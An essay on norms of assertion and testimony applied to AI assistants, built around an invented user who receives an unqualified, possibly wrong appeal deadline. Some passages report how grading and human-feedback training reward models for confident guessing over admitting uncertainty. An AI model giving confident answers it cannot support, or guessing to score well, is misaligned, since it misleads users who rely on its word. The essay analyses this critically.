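# What an AI owes people who take its word: norms of assertion, trust in testimony, hedging and abstention

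## Assertion, testimony and deference: the terms of the question

An assertion is the speech act of putting a claim forward as true. People use assertions to pass on information, argue and coordinate plans, and hearers believe many of them without checking. Philosophers of language ask whether a speaker may assert only what is true, only what they know, or anything they have good reason to believe. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, ask when a hearer may believe what someone says. Both debates developed around human speakers, but AI assistants now answer questions that people used to put to clerks, doctors and neighbours, and many users act on the answers without checking them. What an assistant, or the company behind it, owes those users depends on the answers to both questions.

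A user called Mara has received a letter refusing her a benefit and asks an AI assistant how long she has to appeal. "You have 30 days," it replies. She believes it and plans to write the appeal in the fourth week. If the real deadline falls before then, she loses her chance to appeal. In this invented example, the assistant answers 90 of 100 such questions correctly, and it words its ten wrong answers the same way as the right ones, with no warning. Mara therefore can't tell from the answer whether it is right.

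That uniform tone comes from how language models, the programs behind such assistants, are trained. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post by the company that makes ChatGPT, that text has no labels marking statements true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Spelling follows consistent patterns, and spelling errors disappear as models grow. An arbitrary, rarely mentioned fact such as someone's birthday follows no pattern, but the model can still produce a well-formed date. An appeal deadline poses a similar problem, since "14 days" fits the sentence as well as "30 days" does. Developers then train the model further to make answers more likely when human raters or automatic graders score them highly. If a grader gives a point for a correct answer and nothing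 for either an error or "I don't know", guessing earns a higher average score than abstaining. Some assistants also run a search and add the retrieved pages to the text the model works from, which helps if the pages are current and concern the right benefit. The model's fluency comes from the first stage of training, whether or not later training or a search has supplied the correct deadline.

To illustrate the effect of grading, OpenAI compares two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and gave no answer to 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left 52% unanswered. If only correct answers count, the older model ranks slightly higher. But of the questions each model attempted, the older one got about a quarter right and the newer one nearly half. Mara can still lose her appeal even though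 her imaginary assistant does far better than either model.

### What counts as asserting

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili define asserting as claiming that something is the case. They start from the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between the content of a sentence and the force with which someone utters it. Anyone who says "If the deadline is 30 days, I have time" utters the words "the deadline is 30 days" without claiming that it is. Asserting is still the default use of a declarative sentence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*. An assertion without a qualifier such as "probably" or "I think" is called a flat-out assertion.

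Suppose a human clerk at the benefits office answered Mara instead of the assistant, and said "30 days, at a guess". A guess also presents its content as true in some sense, which is why Pagin and Marsili find the phrase "presents as true" too weak to define assertion. Assertions and guesses differ more clearly in what the speaker must answer for afterwards. On the commitment accounts that Pagin and Marsili survey, someone who asserts a claim takes on a duty to give grounds for it when a hearer properly challenges it, or else to withdraw it. If the clerk had asserted the claim, Mara could ask "How do you know?" and expect an answer, but a clerk who only guessed can reply that he never claimed to know.

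If the clerk says "My colleague says it's 30 days", he asserts only what his colleague says about the deadline. If he relies on her but tells Mara flatly "You have 30 days", he asserts the deadline himself, although on John MacFarlane's version of the commitment account he may respond to a challenge by referring Mara to the colleague. A clerk who reads the refusal letter aloud because Mara has mislaid her glasses does not vouch for what it says. Similarly, an actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage does not vouch for it, since the audience isn't meant to believe it of him.

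Philosophers disagree about whether predictions are assertions. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, whose classification appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion*, list predictions among the statement-like acts. Most of these acts meet their definition of assertion, but suggestions and suppositions do not. Matthew Benton and John Turri treat predicting as a separate act with its own norm. The dispute applies to "The tribunal will probably find for you" but not to "You have 30 days", which reports an existing rule.

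AI companies draw a similar line in their guidelines for how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) separates sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. A persuasive essay written on request is performative. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) considers a user who wants invented government statistics for a satirical article, and holds that supplying them is not lying because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Mara does have that expectation. She asked a practical question and got an unqualified answer, so the reply appears to be an assertion, though whether software can make assertions is a separate dispute.

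### Telling and believing

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone something in a way that can give them a reason to believe it. Some philosophers equate it with assertion, while others demand more. C. A. J. Coady's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, requires that the statement be evidence for the claim, that the speaker have the competence or credentials to state it truly, and that the statement address people who need evidence on an unresolved question. Critics reply that a hopelessly unreliable speaker who announces that humans often burst into flames has still testified, though badly. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two senses of testimony. In the first, a speaker testifies by reasonably intending to convey information. In the second, a speaker testifies when a hearer reasonably takes the communication to convey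 information. The second sense suits Mara's exchange better, because it does not depend on what the assistant intended, if it intended anything.

Mara also defers. To defer is to believe a claim because a source said it, without weighing the evidence oneself. If she had found the time limit in her letter and then asked the assistant, its answer would have been one reason among others. Linda Zagzebski holds that the word of a genuine authority should replace the hearer's other reasons, not just add to them. Suppose Mara dimly remembers a neighbour who had only two weeks to appeal. If the assistant counts as an authority, then on Zagzebski's view Mara should no longer treat that memory as a reason. Lackey and Katherine Dormandy would still count it, as a weak reason against a very strong one. Lackey worries that replacement could justify a believer in accepting an otherwise reliable pastor's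 word that women are inferior to men. Calling Mara's belief deference doesn't settle this dispute or whether she was entitled to form the belief.

Deference also leaves the speaker with the job of defending the claim. Sanford Goldberg argues that someone who asserts a claim authorises the hearer to pass challenges back. If Mara's sister asks how she knows about the 30 days, Mara, who has no other evidence, can answer that the assistant told her, and backing up the claim becomes the assistant's job. Much therefore depends on what evidence the speaker had before making the claim.

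### One sentence, different verdicts

Timothy Williamson gave the debate its usual form in 1996 with a schema, which Pagin and Marsili state as "One must: assert p only if p has C", where p is the claim and C is a condition that the philosopher has to fill in. The truth norm requires that p be true, and the knowledge norm requires that the speaker know p. The justification norm requires only that the speaker have, or that there be for the speaker, good enough reasons to believe p. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the truth and knowledge norms are both factive, meaning that no false assertion can satisfy them, though one can satisfy the justification norm.

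The clerk is useful again here, because a clerk can uncontroversially know things. In each row below he tells Mara "You have 30 days".

| What lies behind the words | Truth norm | Knowledge norm | Justification norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has just read the regulation in force, and the limit is 30 days | Met | Met | Met |
| He read the official page, but an amendment this morning cut the limit to 14 days | Broken | Broken | Met |
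| He read an official page that nobody has updated for years; the limit has since gone up to 60 days and back to 30 | Met | Broken | Met |
| He made the number up, and it happens to be right | Met | Broken | Broken |

The case of the neglected page copies a standard example in which someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped days ago at exactly that hour. The belief is reasonable but true only by accident, and most philosophers don't consider it knowledge. They call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier.

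Of the assistant's answers to 100 questions like Mara's, 90 satisfy the truth norm and 10 violate it. If the only support for each answer is this nine-in-ten record, all 100 may violate the knowledge norm, including the correct ones. Williamson holds that it is wrong to tell someone flat-out that their lottery ticket lost merely because the odds were against it, however long the odds, since the speaker does not know that it lost. Under the justification norm, either all 100 answers are acceptable or none are, depending on whether 90% is good enough. Some defenders of that norm require stronger justification when the stakes are higher. In an example from Pagin and Marsili, a cook who is fairly sure that a defrosted curry contains no cheese may say so to a guest who mildly dislikes cheese, but not to one with a deadly allergy. Mara's position is closer to that of the allergic guest.

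### Four meanings of "norm"

For Williamson, the norm constitutes assertion much as the rules of chess constitute chess. To assert is to perform the act that this rule governs. Someone who breaks the rule is still asserting, so a lie about Mara's deadline is still an assertion. Pagin doubts the comparison, in an argument that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*. Chess players rarely disagree about the rules and can look them up when they do, whereas philosophers who assert things perfectly well have argued for decades about which rule they are following. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp answer that philosophers disagree about general principles, but speakers agree about particular cases. Pagin and Marsili reply that philosophers also disagree about what the cases show.

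A norm can also be a rule that a community enforces, like keeping to one side of the road. People enforce a norm of assertion by challenging speakers, reproaching them and ceasing to trust them. Charles Sanders Peirce described assertion this way, holding that a speaker becomes liable to social penalties if the claim proves false, unless there is a sufficient excuse. Such a rule can change, and a community could hold machines to a stricter or looser one than people. Researchers can find out what the rule is through observation and experiment. It is much less obvious that they could do so for a rule that supposedly belongs to the nature of assertion.

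Moral duties to the hearer cover questions, silences and deeds as well as assertions. Betraying a secret may be wrong even if the speaker satisfies every norm of assertion, and it may be right to break those norms by lying to save a life. In Mara's case, the moral duties depend on facts that the schema leaves out, such as how much she stands to lose and whether she has any other way to find out. They may also require more than a well-founded answer, for example a reminder that the refusal letter should state the time limit.

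Finally, a norm can be a design standard that a company writes for its product. Anthropic wants a model that "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true" and whose stated confidence matches the evidence. It rules out even white lies, which makes the standard stricter than ordinary human practice. The clause about belief would by itself permit a false answer to Mara if the model "believed" it, so her protection has to come from the requirement that confidence match the evidence. OpenAI asks its assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, but treats honesty as a default that explicit instructions can override. In one of its examples, a developer tells a bot to conceal which model it runs on, and the Model Spec treats "I'm not sure" as a compliant reply. Instructions could not override a rule that made assertion what it is. A company might also decide that 90% accuracy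 on benefits questions is good enough to launch, in which case Mara's assistant would meet its design standard even when it gave her the wrong deadline.

### Breaking a norm without deserving blame

The clerk who read the official page an hour after the amendment told Mara something false. He broke both the truth norm and the knowledge norm, yet few people would blame him. Keith DeRose explains this by distinguishing two kinds of propriety. An assertion has primary propriety if it satisfies the norm, and secondary propriety if the speaker reasonably thinks it does. The careful clerk's assertion has only secondary propriety. A clerk who reasonably believes the limit is 14 days but says "30 days", and happens to be right, satisfies the truth norm but deserves no credit for it.

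Lackey and Mikkel Gerken, among other critics, find the distinction too convenient. They argue that if speakers are blameless when they reasonably believe they meet the condition, then reasonable belief seems to be the real condition and should be stated as the norm. Pagin adds that when people judge that the careful clerk spoke properly, they don't say which kind of propriety they mean, so each side can cite the judgment as evidence for its own theory.

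Even if we accept the excuse, it fits Mara's assistant poorly. The clerk could not have foreseen his error, but a company that has measured its assistant's record knows in advance that about ten in every hundred answers will be false, though not which ten. It has still let the assistant give all hundred without qualification.

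## Whether an AI asserts anything, and who answers for what it says

If Mara complained about the wrong deadline, the company could try a bolder defence than the careful clerk's. It could argue that software asserts nothing, so the assistant broke no norm of assertion. Several philosophers accept the premise, for different reasons. But the company would still need a separate argument to show that nobody answers for what the assistant said.

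### Function and sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) make a detailed case against AI assertion in their paper *AI assertion*. They hold that an entity can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, meaning that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They include the second requirement because they see assertion as a social practice with norms, and they think a norm isn't in force for a speaker if nobody can hold the speaker to it.

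A model that has only learned to predict the next word fails the functional requirement, because its outputs have only the function of being probable. If developers then tune the model for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, sticking to its sources), its outputs may acquire the function of being true. Butlin and Viebahn accept this, but argue that nobody can sanction even a tuned model.

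Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three conditions for sanctioning on this account: hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Mara can stop trusting her assistant, and some models may have the required sensitivity because human ratings shape them during training. But Butlin and Viebahn deny that losing credibility is bad for a model. They argue that it has no interests, and that to have any it would probably need to be conscious or to care about something. They compare it to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report a wrong reading. The thermometer responds to its users' distrust, but its readings still don't seem to be assertions.

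Suppose hundreds of users report that the model gave them wrong deadlines, and the company retrains or withdraws it. Retraining is like recalibrating the thermometer, because it changes later outputs without making the model worse off. Withdrawal hurts the company, which loses customers, but not the model. As long as models have no interests, neither case refutes Butlin and Viebahn.

Retraining raises the question of why harm should matter. People reproach careless speakers largely to make them more careful, and a correction that reliably changes a model's answers does the same job without hurting anyone. Butlin and Viebahn would point to the thermometer to show that this isn't enough. But as Williams and Bayne reply, the thermometer lacks more than interests. It can't defend or explain a reading, switch from reporting to joking, or represent the world in anything like the way a belief does.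 They expect the intuition that it can't assert anything to weaken if we imagine it with those abilities, which seems right. The example therefore shows that responding to distrust isn't enough for assertion, but it doesn't show that interests are what is missing.

The sanction requirement also has an awkward consequence. Suppose two assistants give the same answers and respond identically to correction, but only one is conscious and minds when people distrust it. On Butlin and Viebahn's account, only the conscious one might be able to assert. Mara could not tell them apart, and she would lose her appeal either way.

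### Asserting by degrees

Williams and Bayne think the case for chatbot assertion deserves an answer too. People use chatbots because they are informative often enough, so informing is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, such as stating, asking, warning and pretending. A researcher who complains that a model "hallucinated" a deadline, but doesn't mind that it invented a dragon for a bedtime story, relies on the difference between stating and pretending. After making a claim, chatbots also often behave as the commitment accounts expect a speaker to behave. If Mara asks "How do you know?", the assistant will usually offer grounds, and if she shows it the regulation, it will probably withdraw the claim.

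Critics object that a system trained on text cannot understand words like "red" or "feathery". Williams and Bayne answer that a blind person can partly grasp "red" through its connections with other concepts, and that most leading systems now also process images and sound. One could add that understanding a word like "deadline" hardly depends on sight.

Another objection is that assertion requires beliefs and intentions, which an AI may lack. Ants that happen to trace a true sentence in the sand assert nothing, because they don't intend to produce speech. Bernard Williams went further and tied the concept of assertion to deciding whether to say what one believes. In reply, Williams and Bayne cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who experimented on two LLaMA models and found patterns in the models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along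 those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Something that resembles a belief in this respect apparently influences the output, though it may lack most other features of belief. The evidence for intentions is thinner. Other researchers have found internal states that correspond to tasks such as naming a country's capital, and can start or interrupt a task by altering these states.

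Some theories also require the speaker to reason about the hearer's mind. On Paul Grice's account, a speaker intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. In 2024 Williams and Bayne judged models' grasp of other minds to be brittle at best, but they doubted that children under three could meet Grice's conditions either. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that models perform no speech acts because they cannot learn or understand causal relations, which understanding other minds requires. This conclusion depends on an empirical claim about systems that developers keep changing. Models' grasp of the norms of assertion also seems partial. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) found that they largely recognise paradoxical assertions as odd, but seem to recall a rule instead of reasoning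 about the speaker.

Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters". They compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today. She has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and has those only in part. The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject any such middle ground because they think an utterance either is a speech act or isn't. In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili argues instead that intuitions about chatbots conflict because there are several conceptions of assertion, which machine utterances satisfy to different degrees.

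Proto-assertion fits the mixed evidence better than a plain yes or no, but it doesn't settle whether Mara should have made allowances for the answer she got or could have expected more. A parent makes allowances when a child says "zoo!", and checks with the nursery if it matters. Mara, though, got a complete and confident sentence from a product that invites such questions.

### Pretence and respect

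Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts with the more basic question of whether a chatbot's words mean anything. According to the theories he surveys, words have meaning because speakers intend to communicate, follow conventions they could have broken, or stand in the right causal relation to the things they name. He thinks chatbots meet none of these conditions, which would make the "30 days" on Mara's screen literally meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the same conclusion, arguing that models lack the right intentions. Yet people plainly learn from chatbots. Someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the reply "Ouagadougou" now knows the capital.

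Mallory reconciles the two by treating conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. An actor playing Brutus can use a banana as a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew it intended, and users can likewise treat a chatbot's text as a prop for imagining a character who tells them things. They can do this without being confused. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. When his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, he worried that it had caused delusion. Mallory thinks she was playing along. Pretence can also convey real information. A teacher who says that Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot invites the class to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn where the town is.

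Williams and Bayne object that Mallory leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, since on his view the chatbot is only a more effective prop. Mara doesn't seem to be pretending, either, since she planned her appeal around the answer. Mallory can reply that a traveller looking for Crotone may also rely on the pretence that Italy is a boot. But that reply doesn't help the company. If a map puts Crotone on the heel, the traveller who ends up in the wrong place will complain to the publisher, and won't accept the excuse that the boot was only a figure of speech. A company that supplies props for answering practical questions is in much the same position.

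Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a moral argument that present-day models don't assert. He says a cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", a disposition to give the hearer's goal in the conversation its proper weight and to speak accordingly. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone shown this respect owes it in return, because withholding it is free-riding on the other's effort. Mara would owe the clerk an apology or an explanation if she walked away while he was in mid-sentence, but she would owe the assistant nothing if she closed the browser tab while it was still writing. Almotahari infers that the assistant has no discursive respect for her and is not a cooperative speaker. Asserting, as he uses the word, requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when a conversation goes well, and that requires the ability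 to cooperate.

He reserves "assertion" for one way of passing on knowledge. He accepts that small children assert things in the everyday sense, and that people can learn from models, perhaps as they learn from a reliable clock. The closed tab may show only that nobody can wrong the assistant, because rudeness can't hurt it. The assistant could still have a stable tendency to give users relevant and true answers, which is the part of cooperation Mara relied on. Almotahari would answer that such a tendency isn't discursive respect, because it gives the speaker no claim to respect in return. He may be right, but then his argument is about what users owe the model, and it leaves open what anyone owes the users.

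### Indifference to truth

Another objection is that chatbots produce bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, statements made without regard for their truth. The best-known version is *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) by Hicks and colleagues, though *Beyond bullshit*, a paper about chatbot apologies, lists writers who drew the connection as early as 2022. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, traces this indifference to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that relies on human raters. According to DeVilling, the raters tend to choose full, polished and confident answers over admissions of ignorance, so the model learns to sound sure whatever the evidence. In his example, a model without access to any shipping records tells a customer to expect a parcel in three to five business days. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive the customer.

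*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the diagnosis with experiments, including tests of how training on human preferences affected two models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. It found that this training systematically produced disregard for truth. These are small, older models, so the result shows what such training can do but is weaker evidence about assistants whose developers also train them for accuracy.

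DeVilling's remedy counts against the idea that language models are indifferent to truth by nature. He wants developers to reward justified confidence, including admissions of uncertainty and refusals to answer without evidence. If this would work, the indifference comes from a particular reward scheme, and Butlin and Viebahn are right that tuning can give outputs a descriptive function. OpenAI's newer model left about half the SimpleQA questions unanswered, which suggests that developers can already partly do this. A scheme that rewarded only pleasing answers would be unlikely to produce a model that declined so often. Still, aiming for correct answers isn't the same as aiming for well-founded ones, because a lucky guess is also correct.

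Indifference to the truth wouldn't excuse the company in any case. The clerk who made up a number for Mara was bullshitting, but he still asserted that she had 30 days, and his indifference is a reason to blame him. Almotahari suspects that calling language models bullshitters may even give them too much credit, since a human bullshitter at least understands how truth ought to govern what people say.

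### Speaking through the assistant

If the assistant can't answer for the deadline, perhaps someone else asserted it through the assistant. Philip Nickel suggested this approach to machine speech in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013). He imagines a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop to ask for a bag of flour. She speaks, but the request is his and he is responsible for it. Philosophers call this proxy speech. When the proxy states something on another's behalf, as a company's spokesperson does, they call it proxy assertion. Nickel proposes that law or convention should settle who is responsible for what a machine says.

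The candidates are the developer, who trains the model, and the deployer, who builds it into a service. They may be the same company. Green and Michel assign a machine's speech acts to the people and organisations behind it. Their clearest example is a police department whose system issues traffic fines, where the department is responsible for each fine. Likewise, if the benefits office had put the assistant on its own website to advise claimants, the office would seem to be telling Mara that she has 30 days. A general-purpose assistant is a harder case, because nobody at the company had considered her benefit or endorsed the figure. Williams and Bayne conclude that such conversations have no clear principal, meaning a party whose assertion it is. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), a chatbot cannot speak in law, so either the user or the company answers for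 harm that its words cause.

Williams and Bayne take a further objection from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out a prepared statement only passes on another's assertion. A spokesperson who is free to answer questions makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can blame her if she gets it wrong. An assistant that composes its own replies looks more like the spokesperson, but then it would need the understanding and attitudes that the proxy view was meant to do without. This is a difficulty for proxy assertion as a theory of what the assistant is doing. It matters less for who is responsible, because an employer has to answer for sending out an unreliable spokesperson whether or not the spokesperson makes assertions of her own.

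Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks the proxy view also fails on responsibility. Speech creates obligations to particular people. If you tell a friend that the bank opens on Sundays, you owe it to that friend, not to the world at large, to be right and to have a good reason for saying so. Löhr imagines an "Alexa 2.0" that takes a year or so to adapt to its owner. If the owner orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. But suppose Alexa says the sun is shining when it isn't, or fails to turn on the oven at six as the owner asked. Löhr thinks blaming Amazon would be out of place, because the company could neither control nor predict the particular mistake, and the device isn't defective, since it is still learning. Alexa doesn't seem able to bear responsibility either, so nobody answers to the owner, which Löhr calls a speech act responsibility gap.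 He sees two ways out, which are to broaden the notion of responsibility until it covers chatbots or to accept that they don't speak and that we have no words for what they do, and he prefers the first.

These examples depend heavily on a device that has to get to know its owner. The time limit for an appeal doesn't depend on Mara's tastes, so the assistant can get it right without getting to know her first. The company also has a great deal of control over the answers, even without controlling each sentence. It decides whether the assistant takes questions about benefits at all, which sources it searches and how confident it sounds. It also knew the error rate.

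Löhr could reply that this makes the company responsible for its product in general, whereas Mara wants someone to answer to her. But a general failing can wrong particular people. A bus company that posts an out-of-date timetable owes something to the passengers it strands, whether a person or a machine produced the timetable. The company that invited Mara's question could owe her something for the same reason. Löhr's gap remains in a narrower form, because the company would have more trouble defending the claim itself. If Mara asks how it knows that she has 30 days, the honest answer may be that it doesn't know, but that the assistant is usually right about such things.

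### A norm on action

Much of this dispute matters only if assertion has a sui generis norm, meaning one that doesn't derive from a more general norm. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, argues that it doesn't. Williamson had supported such a norm with cases like the lottery ticket, where it seems wrong to assert something that is very probably true. Greenberg accepts for the sake of argument that these assertions are wrong, but explains why with two simpler claims. The sincere assertions we criticise in this way are actions based on the speaker's belief in what they say, and people ought not to act on epistemically faulty beliefs.

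Suppose you tell a tourist that the station is round the corner. Someone could criticise your aim, if the "tourist" is obviously a terrorist who wants to blow the station up, or criticise you for acting on a belief that you had no good evidence for. Greenberg finds the same pattern in actions other than speech. When Theresa May called an early election in 2017 and lost her majority, critics could say that she lacked sufficient evidence that she would gain seats, and they would be faulting her decision as well as her belief. Similarly, in the law of negligence, merely holding an unreasonable belief is not an offence, but acting on one can be.

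Greenberg doesn't say whether a faulty belief is one that is false, unjustified or short of knowledge, so he leaves open whether the truth, knowledge or justification norm is the right norm on action. He rejects Pagin's simpler proposal that unfounded assertions are wrong because they mislead people, since that would make the fault moral when it seems to be epistemic. His account covers only sincere assertions, and he treats lies separately, as deception. A defender of a special norm for assertion might call this untidy. Greenberg replies that it would be odd to tell a liar "You shouldn't have said that if you didn't know it".

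Greenberg's argument concerns human speakers, and a model without beliefs could not break his norm. But the people who release the model have beliefs, and releasing it is an action. If Greenberg is right, his norm applies to actions, so the company gains nothing by denying that its assistant asserts. One can also write a rule for machines that doesn't depend on whether they assert. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes that an AI system should state a claim flatly only if it can supply a certificate that others can check.

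A company that released the assistant without testing it, on a hunch that its answers were reliable, would be negligent in the way Greenberg describes. Mara's company did test it, so its belief about the assistant's accuracy isn't faulty. A critic would have to object that the company, knowing how accurate the assistant was, let it give every answer without a warning.

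## The truth norm and the knowledge norm

The company could answer such a critic that 90 of every 100 users got the right deadline. That defends those 90 answers under the truth norm, but not under the knowledge norm. Williamson defended the knowledge norm in *Knowing and Asserting* (1996) and again in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), where he states it as "One must: assert p only if one knows p". He compares asserting without knowledge to giving a command without authority. A private who orders his platoon to retreat still gives an order, but he has no right to give it.

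### The evidence from conversation

Most of the evidence for the knowledge norm comes from the way people talk. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it sounds absurd to assert sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't know that it is". Yet the sentence may well be true, since it often rains without a given person knowing. People can also easily suppose that it is true, as in "If it's raining and I don't know it, I'll get soaked when I go out".

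The truth norm alone doesn't explain why nobody can properly assert "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining", because the sentence can be true. The knowledge norm does explain it. Let K stand for "the speaker knows that" and p for "it is raining". To assert the sentence properly, the speaker must know it, which gives K(p and not-Kp). Someone who knows a conjunction knows both halves, so Kp and K(not-Kp). Nobody can know a falsehood, so K(not-Kp) implies not-Kp. The speaker would then both know and not know that it is raining, which is impossible. Since nobody can know such a sentence about themselves, nobody can properly assert one.

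Other evidence comes from how people challenge assertions. "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any assertion, even one that doesn't mention knowledge, and speakers can't avoid answering by saying that they never claimed to know. If they have no answer, they often fall back on "I think so" or "probably", which hearers take as a retreat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Unger discussed this question in 1975. "Do you really know that?" is more aggressive, and "You don't know that!" more aggressive still. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, argues that this scale makes sense if knowledge is what gives a speaker the authority to assert. The first question hints that the speaker may lack this authority, the second openly questions it, and the third challenge denies it.

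Questions follow a similar pattern. "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" are requests for the same information. "I don't know" is a good reply to the first, even though the question was about the meeting, not the speaker's state of mind. "I can't say" is also a good reply, and Benton reads it as an admission that the speaker lacks permission to assert. If the assistant had told Mara "I don't know", she might have been disappointed, but she would have accepted it as a relevant reply.

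Jonathan Adler found less familiar evidence in the way people combine what they tell each other. Suppose two people are solving a murder, and one says that Miss Scarlett did it or the weapon was a wrench. The other replies that the wrench is too heavy for Miss Scarlett, so it can't be both. If the first speaker merely thought her claim probable, this reply should count against it. Say she gave a 50% chance to Scarlett with the wrench, 20% to Scarlett with some other weapon, 20% to somebody else with the wrench, and 10% to neither, so that her claim started at 90%. Ruling out Scarlett with the wrench leaves 50 points, of which 40 support her claim, so its probability drops to 80%. Yet people hear the reply as a helpful addition, not an objection. That makes sense if they take the first speaker to know that her claim is true, because she would already have ruled out "neither".

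McKinnon (2012), in *Reasonable Assertions*, denies that "How do you know?" challenges the speaker's knowledge. A clerk who answers "I checked the official page this morning" has given a good reason, and most people would accept it without asking whether it amounts to knowledge. The question may be a conventional way of asking for grounds. Moore's sentences are harder to explain this way, because the speaker explicitly denies knowing.

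### One ticket in a million

Lotteries offer a more direct test of whether a high probability is enough. Suppose you hold one of a million lottery tickets, only one of which can win. A friend with no inside information tells you flatly, "Your ticket will lose." The probability that he is right is 99.9999%, and if he is right, he satisfies the truth norm. You could still feel cheated on learning that he was only going by the odds, because he spoke as if he knew something about the draw.

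A defender of the truth norm might reply, as Williamson notes, that speakers ought to have evidence that their claims are true, and that the friend had too little. If people must not bury anyone who isn't dead, they should have evidence of death first, and how much they need depends on how bad a mistake would be. But a mistake about the ticket might hardly matter, since you may not care much about winning and the result may be due in a few minutes. The friend then runs a one-in-a-million risk of giving you a harmless, short-lived false belief. People take much bigger risks whenever they chat about the weather, so the truth norm together with ordinary caution should allow what he said.

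Requiring a higher probability doesn't help either. Suppose a newspaper misprints one winning number in ten thousand. A reader who sees that ticket 482,113 has won may say so without hedging, although her chance of error is a hundred times the friend's. And if 99.9999% were enough for "It will lose", the friend could say the same of every ticket. Of his million assertions, 999,999 would be true, but together they would imply that no ticket wins, when one must. The knowledge norm forbids all of them, assuming he doesn't know of any ticket that it will lose. Philosophers disagree about why he doesn't know. Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, suggests that knowledge requires ruling out salient chances of error, and a lottery makes the chance of error very salient.

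Some people don't find the friend's remark improper, including John Turri, who has defended the knowledge norm. Benton therefore gives the lottery case less weight than the other evidence. It is also acceptable to say "Come off it, your ticket didn't win" in a joking tone, because the tone shows that the speaker isn't making a flat-out assertion.

If the friend's remark is improper, though, a better success rate might not be enough to make the assistant's answers proper. Suppose the company cut the assistant's errors on benefits questions from ten in a hundred to one in a million. Mara would have every reason to prefer it to a human clerk. But the friend's remark had no connection with the draw, and he would have said the same about the winning ticket. The assistant could still resemble him if the only support for each answer was that such answers are nearly always right. It would resemble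 the newspaper reader if the deadline in the regulation affected what it told her.

### Captain Aubrey's prediction

Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, argues that the truth norm explains the evidence better, provided we add the conversational norms that govern all speech acts. His main counterexample to the knowledge norm is a prediction, which Benton (2012) describes and criticises in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*. Captain Jack Aubrey has long experience of fighting the French navy and has spent the day watching ships manoeuvre. At two in the afternoon he says "The French will wait until nightfall to attack". Nobody has intercepted the French orders, so Aubrey doesn't know this even if it turns out to be true, but he seems fully entitled to say it. Weiner also appeals to retrodictions, which are similar claims about the past, such as a detective naming the burglar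 from the style of the break-in before finding any other clue.

Weiner explains the lottery case using Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. Cooperative speakers try to be informative, so they don't usually tell you what you can already work out. You know the odds as well as your friend does, so when he says your ticket will lose, you assume he has something better to go on, such as a tip that someone has rigged the draw. His claim was true, but it misled you about his grounds for it.

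Weiner deals with Moore's sentences by asking what grounds a speaker could have. For most everyday claims, grounds that justify an assertion would normally also give the speaker knowledge, so someone who says that it is raining and then denies knowing it seems to have no good grounds for saying so. Predictions are different, since even the best grounds for them usually fall short of knowledge. Weiner therefore expects that people can make a prediction while denying that they know it. In his example, Pullings asks Aubrey how he knows. Aubrey admits that he doesn't, since they haven't intercepted any orders, but says that this is his prediction.

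Benton replies that by adding "my prediction is", Aubrey retreats from the flat statement he made first. Without those words he would have to say "The French will wait until nightfall, but I don't know that they will", which sounds as bad as Moore's sentences. Pullings's question would also be out of place if flat predictions didn't require knowledge. Benton thinks people excuse such predictions from officers like Aubrey because someone has to make them before anyone can know whether they are true. He and Turri later proposed a separate norm for predicting, which would also remove Weiner's counterexample.

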